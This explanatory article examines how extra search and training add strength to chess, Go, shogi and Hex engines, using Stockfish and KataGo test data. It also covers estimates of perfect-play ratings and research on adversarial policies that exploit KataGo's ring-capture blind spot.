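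The count also depends on which players it includes. Cauwet and colleagues imagine Go players who use their first stones to write a number on the board and resign if the opponent's number is lower. These players would form an enormous number of levels, even though none of them can play Go. The length of the contest also affects the count. A player who wins 60% of single games wins about 73% of nine-game matches, so counting matches instead of games would add levels, especially in a game with dice.

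More importantly, the measure only goes up to the best available player, so it cannot show how far that player is from perfect play. By this measure, chess gained eleven levels as engine ratings rose from 2800 to 3600, although the rules and the value of the starting position stayed the same.

### What would perfect chess be rated?

Guesses at the rating of a perfect chess player run from about 3500 to 6000. The lower ones were mostly based on human games. In *Diminishing returns of increasing search depth*, a thread on a programmers' forum, Graham Laight noted that people draw more often as their ratings rise, and wondered whether a player rated about 3500 might be impossible to beat. The best programs were then rated about 3000. The programmer Robert Hyatt replied that these programs still made so many bad moves that they could improve by at least another 1,000 points.

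Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, measured how much worse players' moves were than those chosen by the engine Rybka 3. Average error fell steadily as ratings rose from 2200 to 2700, and a straight line through the results reached zero error at 3571. An obvious weakness of this method is that a player with zero error agrees with Rybka about everything, including the positions Rybka misjudges. In later course notes, the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), Regan concedes that his engine analysis is only about 3100 to 3200 in strength and that estimates above 3100 need other support. On games from late 2024, the line for average error reached zero at 3193, well below the ratings of existing engines. The line for how often players chose the engine's first move reached 100% only at a rating above 5000.

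The higher guesses extrapolate from the gains that programs make by searching further. In CRoberson's thread *Modern Computer Chess Theory*, Kai Laskos assumed that an extra ply was worth 90 points at a depth of 10 and 70 points at a depth of 20, and that the gain would keep shrinking by about 2.5% a ply. All further plies would then add 2,800 points to a program rated 3200, for a total of 6000. This result is very sensitive to the assumptions, since a gain of 60 points instead of 70 at a depth of 20 would reduce the 2,800 added points to about 1,500. In *Estimated Elo Perfect Play*, a thread from 2016, Laskos extrapolated from doublings of thinking time and got 4400 to 4800.

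Regan has also used an argument that avoids extrapolation. If an engine can score at least a certain percentage against any opponent, no opponent can be rated more than a fixed number of points above it. In 2016 he believed that the best engines could score at least 10%, which would put perfect play no more than 366 points above them by FIDE's table. According to the 2025 notes, Stockfish 17 could plausibly score 25% against anyone if it had classical time and a little randomness in its moves. That would put the limit about 200 points above Stockfish, in the 3800s. By the (1 + p)/2 formula, a score of 25% means that Stockfish would make a decisive error in half its games against a perfect player. Nobody has measured that rate, so the limit depends on a guess.

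Engines have since passed 3500 on the rating lists and are still improving. Stockfish's release notes for version 18 report a gain of up to 46 points over version 17, with version 18 winning four times as many pairs of games as it lost. A 46-point lead means a score of about 57%, so version 17 must have gone wrong in at least 13% of the test games it could have held. Version 17 was therefore not perfect, at least from the openings used in the tests. But version 18's score is well below the 75% that would refute Regan's assumption.

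The highest ratings on current engine lists do not settle whether there is a ceiling either. CCRL (2026), a list run by volunteer engine testers, has Stockfish 18 at 4103, but for Fischer random chess, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. The games are also fast, at 40 moves in two minutes, and the ratings are not on FIDE's scale. They therefore cannot refute the ceiling of 3571 that Regan derived from human ratings, but they do show that 3500 is too low an estimate for the top of an engine list.

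The question is not quite precise, because perfect players can differ in strength against imperfect ones. A contributor to *Perfect play*, another forum thread, pointed out that a player who merely avoided mistakes, without trying to make Stockfish blunder, would usually draw with it and so end up with a rating close to Stockfish's. Regan avoids this problem by asking for the highest rating that any possible player could reach.

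For human opponents, the most useful of these arguments is Regan's from 2012. If a player rated 2800 could draw one game in fifty against perfect play, the perfect player's rating could not exceed 3600. To draw so rarely in 40-move games, the player would need about a 9% chance of a decisive error on every move. If strong players err less often than that, a perfect player's real lead over them is below 800 points, even if engine rating lists show a larger gap.

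## How much does deeper search add in chess?

Searching deeper still makes a chess program stronger, but each extra ply adds much less than it did forty years ago. In the early 1980s, a program that searched one ply deeper than an otherwise identical copy gained over 200 rating points in games against it. For Stockfish 9, released in 2018, a ply beyond the twentieth added about 30 points. Part of the decline is real, because deeper search now saves or wins fewer games. The rest comes from the rating scale, because strong programs draw most of their games with each other, and draws make differences in strength look small.

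### The first self-play matches

The simplest way to measure the value of search is a self-play match, in which a program plays a copy of itself that searches less deeply or has less time. Ken Thompson pioneered the method in 1982 with Belle, then the world computer champion. He ran five matches of 20 games, the first between versions searching three and four plies and the last between versions searching seven and eight. The deeper version led by 246 rating points on average, equivalent to scoring about 16 out of 20, and its lead didn't shrink at the higher depths. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) collects this result and those that followed.

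| Program | Year | Advantage of the stronger copy | Average gain | Games per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belle | 1982 | One ply, depths 3 to 8 | 246 | 20 |
| Belle | 1983 | One ply, depths 4 to 9 | 217 | 20 |
| TechMate | 1988 | Twice the time | 156 | 32 to 1,367 |
| Hitech | 1990 | One ply, depths 4 to 9 | 195 | 16 |
| Lotech | 1990 | One ply, depths 4 to 9 | 232 | 16 |
| Zugzwang | 1994 | Twice the speed | 109 | 50 |
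| Phoenix | 1996 | One ply, depths 3 to 9 | 228 | 20 |
| The Turk | 1997 | One ply, depths 3 to 9 | About 200 | 80 |

Nearly everyone expected the gains from deeper search to taper off. Some of these experiments gave slight evidence that they did, but others gave evidence against it. The Turk's deeper versions scored increasingly well from six plies onwards, and Zugzwang gained steadily through nine doublings of speed.

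The matches were too short to settle the question. A score of 16 out of 20 is compatible with a true lead of about 60 to 420 rating points, so a fall from 250 points a ply to 150 could easily have gone unnoticed. Heinz reanalysed all the experiments and concluded that none reliably measured how much a ply was worth. He estimated that a match needed at least 1,000 games to do so.

### How often another ply changes the move

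In 1985, Monty Newborn proposed a test that takes less computation than self-play. A program can gain from another ply only if the extra search changes its choice of move, so he had Belle search 447 positions from real games to a depth of 11 plies and counted the changes in its choice of best move. The results closely matched Thompson's self-play results.

In 1997 Newborn and Robert Hyatt repeated the test with Hyatt's program Crafty on 347 positions, this time to 14 plies. From the ninth ply to the fourteenth, each further ply changed the chosen move in about 15 to 17% of positions, with hardly any decline. Heinz got a similar result with his program DarkThought, and later found that its chosen move still changed in about 15% of positions at 16 plies.

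At that rate, one more ply would change about ten moves in a 66-move game. A change of move is not always an improvement, so this doesn't show that the program keeps improving as fast as before. In a drawn position, five moves may all hold the draw, and a program that switches from one to another gains nothing against an opponent who plays well. The program may also switch back a ply later. The count mainly shows that these programs were still finding new moves at 14 or 16 plies, so if their gains were shrinking, it was because fewer of the changes affected the result.

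### Fritz 6 and the first clear decline

Heinz ran a self-play experiment with the commercial program Fritz 6 that was large enough to detect a decline in the benefit of an extra ply. In 14,650 games, one copy of the program searched a ply deeper than the other, from six plies against five up to twelve against eleven. The copies had equal memory and played each opening twice, with colours reversed. The depths were nominal, because Fritz still searched some lines deeper and cut others short. In another 2,500 games, played to check the set-up, both copies searched eight plies and White scored 51.4%, so the openings were fair.

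Heinz later extended every match to 3,000 games. Haworth's *Self-play* (2002) gives the full results for the deeper-searching copy. The last column is calculated from those results.

| Depths | Wins | Draws | Losses | Rating gain | Wins per loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 v 5 | 56% | 31% | 13% | 159 | 4.2 |
| 7 v 6 | 55% | 36% | 10% | 169 | 5.6 |
| 8 v 7 | 49% | 40% | 11% | 137 | 4.4 |
| 9 v 8 | 48% | 41% | 11% | 134 | 4.3 |
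| 10 v 9 | 42% | 48% | 10% | 115 | 4.2 |
| 11 v 10 | 37% | 51% | 12% | 92 | 3.2 |
| 12 v 11 | 35% | 53% | 12% | 84 | 3.0 |

The gain from an extra ply roughly halved over this range. Before he had all the games, Heinz found with 95% confidence that an extra ply added less at the deepest searches than at the shallowest. Haworth reanalyzed the complete data with a model that treated draws properly. He compared every second match, because odd and even depths may behave differently, and found with more than 99.9% confidence that the deeper copy's score fell as search depth increased.

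The last column suggests that the decline had two stages. The deeper copy won 4.2 games for each loss both at six plies against five and at ten against nine, but its rating gain dropped from 159 to 115, entirely because more games were drawn. It won fewer games for each loss only in the last two matches. Haworth noted that the experiment did not explain why the deeper copy kept losing about one game in nine at every depth, even as wins fell and draws rose.

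### From plies to doublings

Depth has become a poor unit for comparing modern programs. In a series of matches in rebel13.nl's *Experiments*, Stockfish 8 and ProDeo, a much weaker program with an older style of search, both searched to the same nominal depth. ProDeo scored 92% at four plies, 44% at ten and 30% at twelve. Stockfish discards so many moves that its first few plies take very little time and are quite unreliable, and it uses the time it saves to search deeper.

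The meaning of a ply also changes between versions of one program. According to *Useful data*, a collection of test results from the Stockfish project, Stockfish 9 needed to search 208 million positions to reach 30 plies from the start of the game, while Stockfish 17 needed 6.3 million. Between 20 and 33 plies, each further ply multiplied Stockfish 9's work by about 1.4, so doubling its search time added roughly two plies, compared with two fifths of a ply for perfect alpha-beta search alone.

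This is why the two programs in rebel13.nl's test of one extra ply gained so differently as depth increased. ProDeo gained 429 points from its second ply, 134 from its eleventh and 98 from its sixteenth. Stockfish 9 gained 23 points from its second ply, 254 from its ninth, 83 from its sixteenth and 29 from its twenty-first. A copy of Stockfish searching 31 plies scored the same as one searching 30, but they played only 100 games.

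In October 2016 Andreas Strangmüller posted a test of Komodo 9.3, then one of the strongest chess engines, in *Doubling of time control*, a thread on a programmers' forum. Komodo started with 10 seconds for a game plus a tenth of a second per move, and Strangmüller doubled both eight times, to about 43 minutes plus 26 seconds per move. The Chessprogramming wiki describes the design as matches of 3,000 games from 1,500 openings, without endgame databases. The successive doublings added 144, 133, 112, 101, 93, 73, 59 and 51 rating points.

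A forum member fitted a curve to these figures and extended it. On that curve, the next four doublings would add 33, 20, 11 and 7 points, and no amount of time would take Komodo more than about 863 points above its 10-second version. But he chose a type of curve that must level off, so the predicted limit comes partly from that choice.

rebel13.nl ran a similar test with Stockfish 9, which also recorded the draws. The last column is again calculated from the published scores.

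| Slower copy's opponent has, for 40 moves | Games | Gain from doubling | Draws | Wins per loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 1,000 | 109 | 55% | 5.1 |
| 30 seconds | 1,000 | 94 | 59% | 4.5 |
| 1 minute | 500 | 83 | 61% | 4.0 |
| 2 minutes | 500 | 66 | 63% | 3.1 |
| 5 minutes | 200 | 46 | 65% | 2.3 |
| 10 minutes | 100 | 52 | 61% | 2.3 |
| 20 minutes | 100 | 45 | 67% | 2.3 |

Draws explain less of the decline here. The copy with more time won five games for each loss at the fastest speed and about 2.3 games for each loss at the three slowest speeds, so its advantage shrank even when draws are excluded. The slow matches were short, though, and the result of the last one is compatible with a true gain of anywhere from 7 to 85 points.

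Adding up the gains from successive doublings also seems to exaggerate the total gain. Doubling Stockfish's time three times, starting from 15 seconds, gained 109, 94 and 83 points, which add up to 286. In a direct match, a copy with eight times as long as the other led by 253. The other direct matches that allow this comparison also fell short of the sum, though by smaller amounts, except for one that lasted only 100 games. Komodo's eight gains add up to 766 points, but the version with the most time might well have led the one with the least by less than that in a direct match.

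Extra processors help slightly less than extra time, because they duplicate some of each other's work. In an older Stockfish test, a copy with eight times the thinking time gained 218 points over a copy with one minute for the game, and a copy with eight processor threads gained 179. The copy with more time lost five of 1,000 games.

### How draws compress the rating scale

A program can keep halving its errors and still gain less each time. Suppose every game starts level, a decisive error always loses the game, and the two sides never both make one in the same game. Suppose also that each doubling of search halves the number of games in which a program makes such an error.

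| Games with a decisive error, less search | Games with a decisive error, more search | Score with more search | Rating gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 0.600 | 70 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.550 | 35 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.525 | 17 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 0.513 | 9 |

Each doubling of search is equally effective at removing errors, and the stronger copy of the engine always wins two games for each one it loses. But the rating gain halves with each doubling, because the rating formula uses the average score, and a growing share of draws moves that score closer to one half.

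Real programs show the same effect. According to rebel13.nl, engines rated above 3300 on the CCRL list drew 65% of fast games and 75% of games in which they had ten times as long. In another forum thread, *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, one contributor argued from the rating lists that the draw rate depends much more on two engines' average strength than on the gap between them. Two very strong engines will therefore draw often even if one is clearly better.

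The best recent evidence comes from the Stockfish project's matches between version 17 and version 14. The engines played each opening twice, swapping colours between games, and a version won the pair if it scored more than one point from the two games. Each row below covers 35,840 pairs.

| Openings | Time for a game | Version 17's lead | Pairs won | Pairs lost | Pairs level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
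| Balanced | 10 seconds | 108 | 19,151 | 616 | 16,073 |
| Balanced | 60 seconds | 72 | 13,475 | 131 | 22,234 |
| Unbalanced | 10 seconds | 165 | 28,889 | 442 | 6,509 |
| Unbalanced | 60 seconds | 164 | 30,376 | 195 | 5,269 |

In games from balanced openings, version 17's rating lead fell by a third when both versions had six times as long to think. But its ratio of pairs won to pairs lost rose from 31 to 1 at the faster speed to 103 to 1 at the slower. Both versions made fewer losing mistakes with more time, and version 17 reduced its own more sharply. Unbalanced openings, which give one side a clear advantage, produced fewer tied pairs than balanced ones, and version 17's rating lead was almost the same at both speeds.

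The project also found that version 14 needed about six times as much thinking time as version 17 to play level with it in 10-second games, and about 16 times as much in 60-second games. By this measure, too, the newer program's advantage grew with thinking time, even though its rating lead from balanced openings shrank.

These matches also help to separate the two causes of diminishing returns. Giving version 14 eight times as long as version 17 cut version 17's lead from balanced openings by 123 points when the base time was 10 seconds, but by only 64 when it was 60 seconds. On the usual scale, the effect of three doublings therefore fell by almost half. The testers prefer a different scale, which takes 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of pairs won to pairs lost, with a 2–0 pair counting double. Its points are not comparable with ordinary rating points, so only the proportions matter.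 On that scale the two drops were 193 and 157, a decline of about a fifth. Most of the apparent loss therefore came from draws, at least between these two versions and at these speeds. The Stockfish 9 figures suggest a larger real decline, but they come from far fewer games.

Test results from April 2025, copied in *Stockfish*, a thread on the Open Chess forum, suggest that errors keep falling at longer time controls. The two versions tested were almost equally strong. In 15,000 pairs of very short games, one side won both games 217 times. In 37,459 pairs at one of the project's longest time controls, that happened 15 times. Each side plays one game of the pair from the worse side of an unbalanced opening, so winning both usually takes a serious mistake by the opponent. About 48% of games were drawn at both speeds, so the draw rate alone would not have shown the improvement.

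Laskos had expected Komodo to stop gaining from doublings at a rating of about 3700 to 3800, where it would draw every game against itself. In November 2020, after Stockfish 12 had reached about 3700, he withdrew his general claims about limiting ratings and the value of a doubling. He wrote that both depend on the openings, the opponents and how the rating formula treats draws.

Search may also add less when evaluation is better. In very fast games from unbalanced openings, a 20% difference in thinking time was worth about 38 points to Stockfish 7 and 25 to Stockfish 15. Stockfish adopted neural-network evaluation in version 12, and the figure fell below 30 in version 13 and stayed there. The error margins are around five points, so the overall fall is clearer than its timing.

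### Keeping engine championships decisive

Draws have long been a problem for organisers of engine tournaments. According to the Stockfish project's FAQ, top engines of similar strength now draw nearly 100% of their games from balanced openings at rapid or slower speeds. A match played under those conditions would do little to show which engine is stronger.

The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), which runs on powerful hardware at long time controls, chooses the openings for its finalists. In the 100-game superfinal, the two engines play each opening twice, once from each side. A suitable opening gives one side an advantage that may or may not be enough to win. Stockfish's evaluations are scaled so that +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning against an equal opponent, and openings near that value have the least certain results. If both engines win with the favoured side, the pair is level,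 so an engine gains ground by winning with that side and drawing with the other.

*Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) reports a 47% draw rate in the match between Stockfish and Leela that ended in June 2025. Stockfish won 58½–41½, which works out to 35 wins, 18 losses and 47 draws. The opening expert Jeroen Noomen selected the openings, and a typical game lasted almost four and a half hours.

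The FAQ's example of a convincing victory has the same score, with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. Both results convert to a lead of 60 rating points. But an engine that wins 19 games and loses 2 looks far more dominant than one that wins 35 and loses 18, with many of those losses coming from the worse side of an opening. The rating lead depends heavily on the conditions, and a TCEC score is weak evidence of how either engine would do against a person.

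Uski (2026), in *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, reported the latest result in April 2026, and another member of the forum added the earlier ones.

| Season | Stockfish's opponent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | Leela | 58½–41½ |
| 24 | Leela | 52–48 |
| 25 | Leela | 52–48 |
| 26 | Leela | 57–43 |
| 27 | Leela | 58½–41½ |
| 28 | Leela | 57½–42½ |
| 29 | Reckless | 59–41 |

Leela last won a superfinal in season 17, and the scores since then show no sign that the best engines are converging on the same level of play. They would converge if all of them were close to perfect and the openings didn't already decide the result. New releases also still improve on old ones. Stockfish 17.1 gained at most 20 Elo points over version 17 but won nearly twice as many game pairs as it lost.

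### From self-play to games against people

A 50-point gain in self-play may overstate the gain against a grandmaster, because two copies of a program have the same evaluation function. The shallower copy heads for the same kinds of position as the deeper one and falls into traps just beyond its own search that the deeper copy can see. A person loses for other reasons and may be able to avoid positions where another ply matters. Kramnik did this against Fritz in Bahrain when he exchanged queens and locked the pawns. One more ply would have helped Fritz little in those positions, and two copies of Fritz would seldom have reached them when playing each other.

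Self-play can also understate how much a program gains against people. If a program halves its losing mistakes from 4% of games to 2%, it scores about 51% against its older version, a gain of 7 Elo points. Against a person who makes a losing mistake in 80% of games, the old version might exploit 90% of those mistakes and the new version 95%. The program's score would then rise from 86% to 88%, a gain of about 31 Elo points. People make many more mistakes for a better program to exploit, so it can gain more against them as long as the older version was missing some.

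If the older program already punished every mistake, deeper search would add nothing against people, however much it added in self-play, unless it also set them harder problems. Ordinary self-play is poor training for that. Plain minimax values all drawn positions equally, so it doesn't favor the one a person is most likely to lose.

The doubling experiments show that chess programs keep getting stronger against other programs as they search deeper, but working out how many rating points they gain against people requires separate evidence about the mistakes people make.

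### The horizon effect and fortresses

Some mistakes persist even when a program searches much deeper. The best-known cause is the horizon effect, in which a program treats a postponed loss as a prevented one. Suppose a program searches eight plies ahead, and its trapped bishop will be captured on the eighth. If it gives up a pawn to make a threat that the opponent must answer, the capture moves to the tenth ply, beyond its search. The program then scores the position as if the pawn had saved the bishop. It may give up another pawn on the next move for the same reason, and it still loses the bishop in the end. A deeper search would find this capture, but the same error can occur at the new depth limit.

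Modern engines also have a different blind spot, because they skip most moves at any given depth. Stockfish 15.1 considered about 1.5 moves per ply in a 50-ply search, according to the FAQ's estimate. A full minimax search finds any mate in five at a depth of nine plies, but Stockfish may miss one until its nominal depth is much higher if the winning line starts with a move that looks bad enough to discard. It normally returns to discarded moves as the search gets deeper, so more time helps it find these mates.

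Fortresses are harder to resolve by searching deeper. In a fortress, one side has far less material but the other cannot break through. The essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives an example that a beginner could judge. White has extra pieces, including rooks, but no way to use them, while Black never has to capture anything and can shuffle the king about for the rest of the game. Stockfish evaluated the position as clearly winning for White.

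Search fails here because the extra rooks are still on the board after 20 or even 40 plies, and the evaluation function still counts them as an advantage. A person can see without calculating that the position is closed and that no plan can change it. Stockfish corrected its evaluation only after enough moves had been played for its search to reach a draw under the 50-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw once each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. That draw is 100 plies away when the count starts at zero. According to the essay, Leela did no better, although it relies more on its neural network and less on deep search.

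The fault rarely affects Stockfish's results in testing. Its developers accept a change only if it does well in a long series of self-play games, and fortresses come up so seldom that code to recognise them has usually not improved results enough to be accepted. Also, when both copies misjudge the same fortress, neither exploits the other's mistake. There has still been some progress, and in the release notes for Stockfish 18 the developers claim significantly better evaluation of fortresses.

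A machine that misjudges a fortress is unlikely to lose, since it normally has the extra material. But it may trade into the fortress from a position it could have won, allowing a much weaker opponent to draw.

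## Does more search keep adding strength in Go and shogi?

Go programs gain more from extra search than chess programs do. Over a wide range, each doubling of search adds roughly 200 rating points in ordinary games, but far less against an opponent who exploits a flaw in the program's neural network. KataGo lost most of its games to an opponent exploiting one such flaw, even when it examined about ten million positions per move. The argument for shogi is less direct, because here it rests on the game's rules rather than on matches between copies of a program.

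### How the network and the search divide the work

KataGo's network produces two main outputs for any position. The policy is a probability for each legal move, and the value is an estimate of the chance of winning. Without search, the program simply plays a move that the policy favours. With search, it works its way down the tree on each visit, always following the move with the highest total of

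V + c × P × √N / (1 + n),

where V is the average value of the positions it has examined after that move, P is the policy's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to the current position, n is the number of visits to the move, and c is a constant.

The search therefore uses the policy to choose which moves to try first and the value to judge the positions it reaches. Suppose c is 1 and an untried move starts with a value 0.2 below the favourite's. If the policy gives the move a probability of 1%, the program will try it after several hundred visits. If the probability is one in ten thousand, as it was for Lee Sedol's famous 78th move against AlphaGo, the program will first try it after about four million visits.

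The search also trains the network. As the program plays against itself, the policy learns to predict the moves the search chooses, and the value learns to predict who wins. Each round of training builds some of the benefit of searching into the network, so a well-trained program needs less search to reach a given strength.

### How much search adds in Go

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, entirely on games against itself. Without search, its network had a rating of 3,055, according to figures collected in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022). That is close to the 3,144 of the full AlphaGo program that beat Fan Hui. With search, AlphaGo Zero reached about 4,500 after three days of training. That is over 1,400 points higher than without search, but the two ratings may belong to networks trained for different lengths of time.

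A single KataGo network from June 2022 has estimated ratings at several levels of search. The ratings are on the scale of goratings.org, which ranks professional Go players. The top player there had 3,845 points at the time.

| Visits per move | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 2,738 |
| 8 | 3,063 |
| 512 | 4,500 |
| 4,096 | 5,124 |

On this estimate, the network alone plays like a weak professional, and somewhere around 128 visits it overtakes every human. The first three figures come from Wang and colleagues. The last follows from a comparison in Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

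The link to human ratings is weak. Wang and colleagues started from ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals, and used games between programs to estimate KataGo's rating. This assumes that rating differences add up across the chain of programs. The rating differences between KataGo's own search levels are more reliable, because they come from games between versions of KataGo.

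The next table shows these and other results from the two papers as gains per doubling. Pachi is an older Monte Carlo program. AlphaZero is DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, but the figures are for a replica playing Go. The last row is for a Go program that Tseng's team built around a vision transformer, a type of network first developed for images.

| Program | Visits or simulations per move | Total gain | Gain per doubling |
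|---|---|---|---|
| Pachi | 10,000 to 100,000 | 638 | 192 |
| AlphaZero replica | 800 to 16,000 | 1,040 | 241 |
| KataGo, June 2022 | 1 to 8 | 325 | 108 |
| KataGo, June 2022 | 8 to 512 | 1,437 | 240 |
| KataGo, June 2022 | 512 to 4,096 | 624 | 208 |
| KataGo, older network | 1,600 to 80,000 | 834 (extrapolated) | 148 |
| Vision transformer | 32,768 to 65,536 | 111 | 111 |

Wang and colleagues plotted the ratings of several KataGo networks against the logarithm of visits and got roughly straight, parallel lines, so each doubling of visits adds about the same amount of strength at any level. The table suggests some decline in very large searches, but its rows come from different networks and different sets of games. The smallest gain from a large search also came from a program only about as strong as the best humans. That program was far from perfect play, so a lack of room to improve can't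 explain its small gain.

Training can replace a lot of search. The transformer program had an estimated rating of 3,974 with 65,536 visits. KataGo's network of May 2024, which had received about 74 times as much training, had almost the same rating, 3,967, with 64 visits. Some of the difference comes from the type of network, since a conventional network that Tseng's team trained for comparison learned faster than the transformers.

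### Hex, where perfect play is known

Nobody knows how far KataGo is from perfect play on a full-sized Go board. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, studied Hex, where that distance can be measured on small boards. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones set its rating at zero and rated other programs relative to it.

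He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style programs on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, varying the size of the network and the length of training. He saved 2,800 snapshots from these runs and matched them against each other, with 1,024 games per pairing and each side playing Black in half. He then found the highest rating any snapshot reached on each board with a given amount of training computation.

The results followed an S-shaped curve on every board. Programs with very little training played no better than random. After that, each tenfold increase in computation added about 500 points until the programs matched MoHex, where the curve flattened.

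While strength in Hex is still rising with computation, each doubling adds about 150 Elo points, which corresponds to a 70% score against the weaker version. Jones describes this as winning about two games in three, and points out that a simple lottery gives exactly that result. If each player draws one random number per unit of computation and the highest number wins, a player with twice the computation wins two thirds of the time. Every doubling in the lottery adds the same 120 points without limit, but the gains in Hex stop once a program plays perfectly.

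The compute needed to reach perfect play rose about sevenfold with each step in board size. Jones writes that each step also added 500 points to the gap between random and perfect play, although the coefficients of his fitted curve imply about 270. Reaching perfect play on a 9×9 board took just under three hours of training on one graphics card. If the sevenfold rise continued up to a 19×19 Go board, the same card would need nearly 100,000 years. That extrapolates ten steps beyond the data, and Go is a different game, but it suggests how perfect play can be out of reach on a large board even when it is easy to reach on a small one. Within the range he tested, Jones found that curves fitted to small boards predicted the results on larger ones well.

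All of these programs searched 64 positions per move. Jones also varied the search of some trained 9×9 programs from 1 position to 512, and strength again followed a sigmoid. Ten times as much training could replace about 15 times as much search, until the program examined only one position. At that rate, 74 times the training would replace about 160 times the search. The two Go programs above differed by a factor of about 1,000, so the exchange rate for Hex probably doesn't apply exactly to Go, even allowing for the different types of network.

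### Where the power laws hold and where they break

*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) reports similar curves in Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to get five in a row and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. The paper describes the results as power laws. Each player has a strength γ, and a player's expected score is their own γ divided by the sum of both players'. The Elo rating is then 400 × log₁₀ γ, so if γ is proportional to a resource raised to the power α, each tenfold increase in the resource adds 400α rating points.

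| Resource | Game | Exponent α | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network size | Connect Four | 0.88 | 352 |
| Network size | Pentago | 0.87 | 348 |
| Training computation | Connect Four and Pentago | 0.55 | 220 |
| Training computation | Hex, from Jones's data | 1.3 | 520 |

The exponents for Connect Four and Pentago are almost the same, even though a player has at most 7 moves in Connect Four and up to 288 in Pentago. The exponent for Hex is more than twice as large, and Neumann and Gros could not explain why. In Connect Four, the trend continued until the programs were within about ten points of a perfect solver.

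These programs always ran 300 simulations per move. When Neumann and Gros instead fixed the computation available for each move, larger networks ran fewer simulations. Strength rose with network size at first, but this trend stopped holding for the largest networks. With more computation per move, it held up to larger networks. A program with limited time therefore has to divide it between better evaluation and more search, and the best division depends on how much time it has.

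Larger networks can play worse than smaller ones even without a time limit. In a follow-up, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained programs for checkers and for Oware, a game in which players move and capture seeds. In both games, strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. The programs hadn't reached perfect play. Oware programs of the same kind achieved higher ratings with different training settings.

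The proposed explanation concerns which positions come up most often. In checkers and Oware, captured pieces leave the board, so many games end in the same few nearly empty positions. During training, the largest Oware networks kept getting better at evaluating these easy endings, while their evaluation of openings first improved and then got worse. Openings matter much more, because even a simple search can play most endings well. Go and chess games don't converge on a small set of endings, so if the explanation is right, networks for those games may avoid this failure. However, the evidence is mostly a correlation in two games.

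### An attack that search barely stops

All the results so far come from programs playing other programs of the same general kind. Wang and colleagues instead trained an adversary solely to beat KataGo. It played about a million games against fixed copies of KataGo, learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict the replies. Training it took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

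The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search, but it could not exploit KataGo at all once KataGo had just 32 visits per move.

The researchers then barred KataGo from such passes and trained another adversary, which found a much more persistent weakness. The adversary lets KataGo form a large ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. A human in KataGo's position could easily prevent this by capturing the small group first. But KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

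| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already far stronger than any person with a few thousand visits per move, and searching ten million takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, who lose to KataGo. Ratings cannot describe a circle like this, so KataGo's estimated rating of 5,124 points can't be used to predict its results against the adversary.

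People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, the research team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server, and he won even after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each had 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since beaten several more programs this way. The usual argument that the machine examines too many positions for a person to beat it doesn't apply to someone who knows this method.

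### What the repairs achieved

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 test games against a version using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further. It won 47% of games against the repaired network at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000, though the second figure comes from only 40 games.

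Tseng and colleagues tested more thorough repairs. They first attacked KataGo's later networks, which had trained on ring positions for a year or more. In each of nine rounds, they also trained a defender to resist the latest adversary, then trained a new adversary to beat that defender. Finally, they built the transformer program to test whether the weakness came from the conventional type of network, which evaluates the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas.

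New adversaries beat all three defenses. The transformer program lost 78% of its games at 65,536 visits, so the conventional design can't be the sole cause. The defender trained over nine rounds nearly always beat the adversaries it had trained against, but it lost to new ones that made rings of slightly different shapes, which a human would recognize as the same trick. The repairs did make attacks harder, and extra search became much more useful against some of the new adversaries, but not all.

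The last column below converts the win rates into rating differences and divides by the number of doublings.

| Defending program | Adversary's wins, smaller search | Adversary's wins, larger search | Defender's gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | 97.3% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million | 41 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 | 70 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | 37 |
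| Nine-round defender, final adversary | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | 30 |
| Nine-round defender, new adversary that leaves many stones open to capture | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 | 268 |
| Nine-round defender, new adversary that begins by passing | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 | 304 |

Against the first four attacks, doubling the search added 30 to 70 points, compared with 200 or more in ordinary games. The figure of 41 is rough because it depends on 50 games and KataGo ran its largest searches on 1,024 parallel threads, which weakens its play somewhat. Against the last two attacks, extra search helped at least as much as it normally does. All six attacks exploit rings, so search can correct some errors much better than other, closely related ones.

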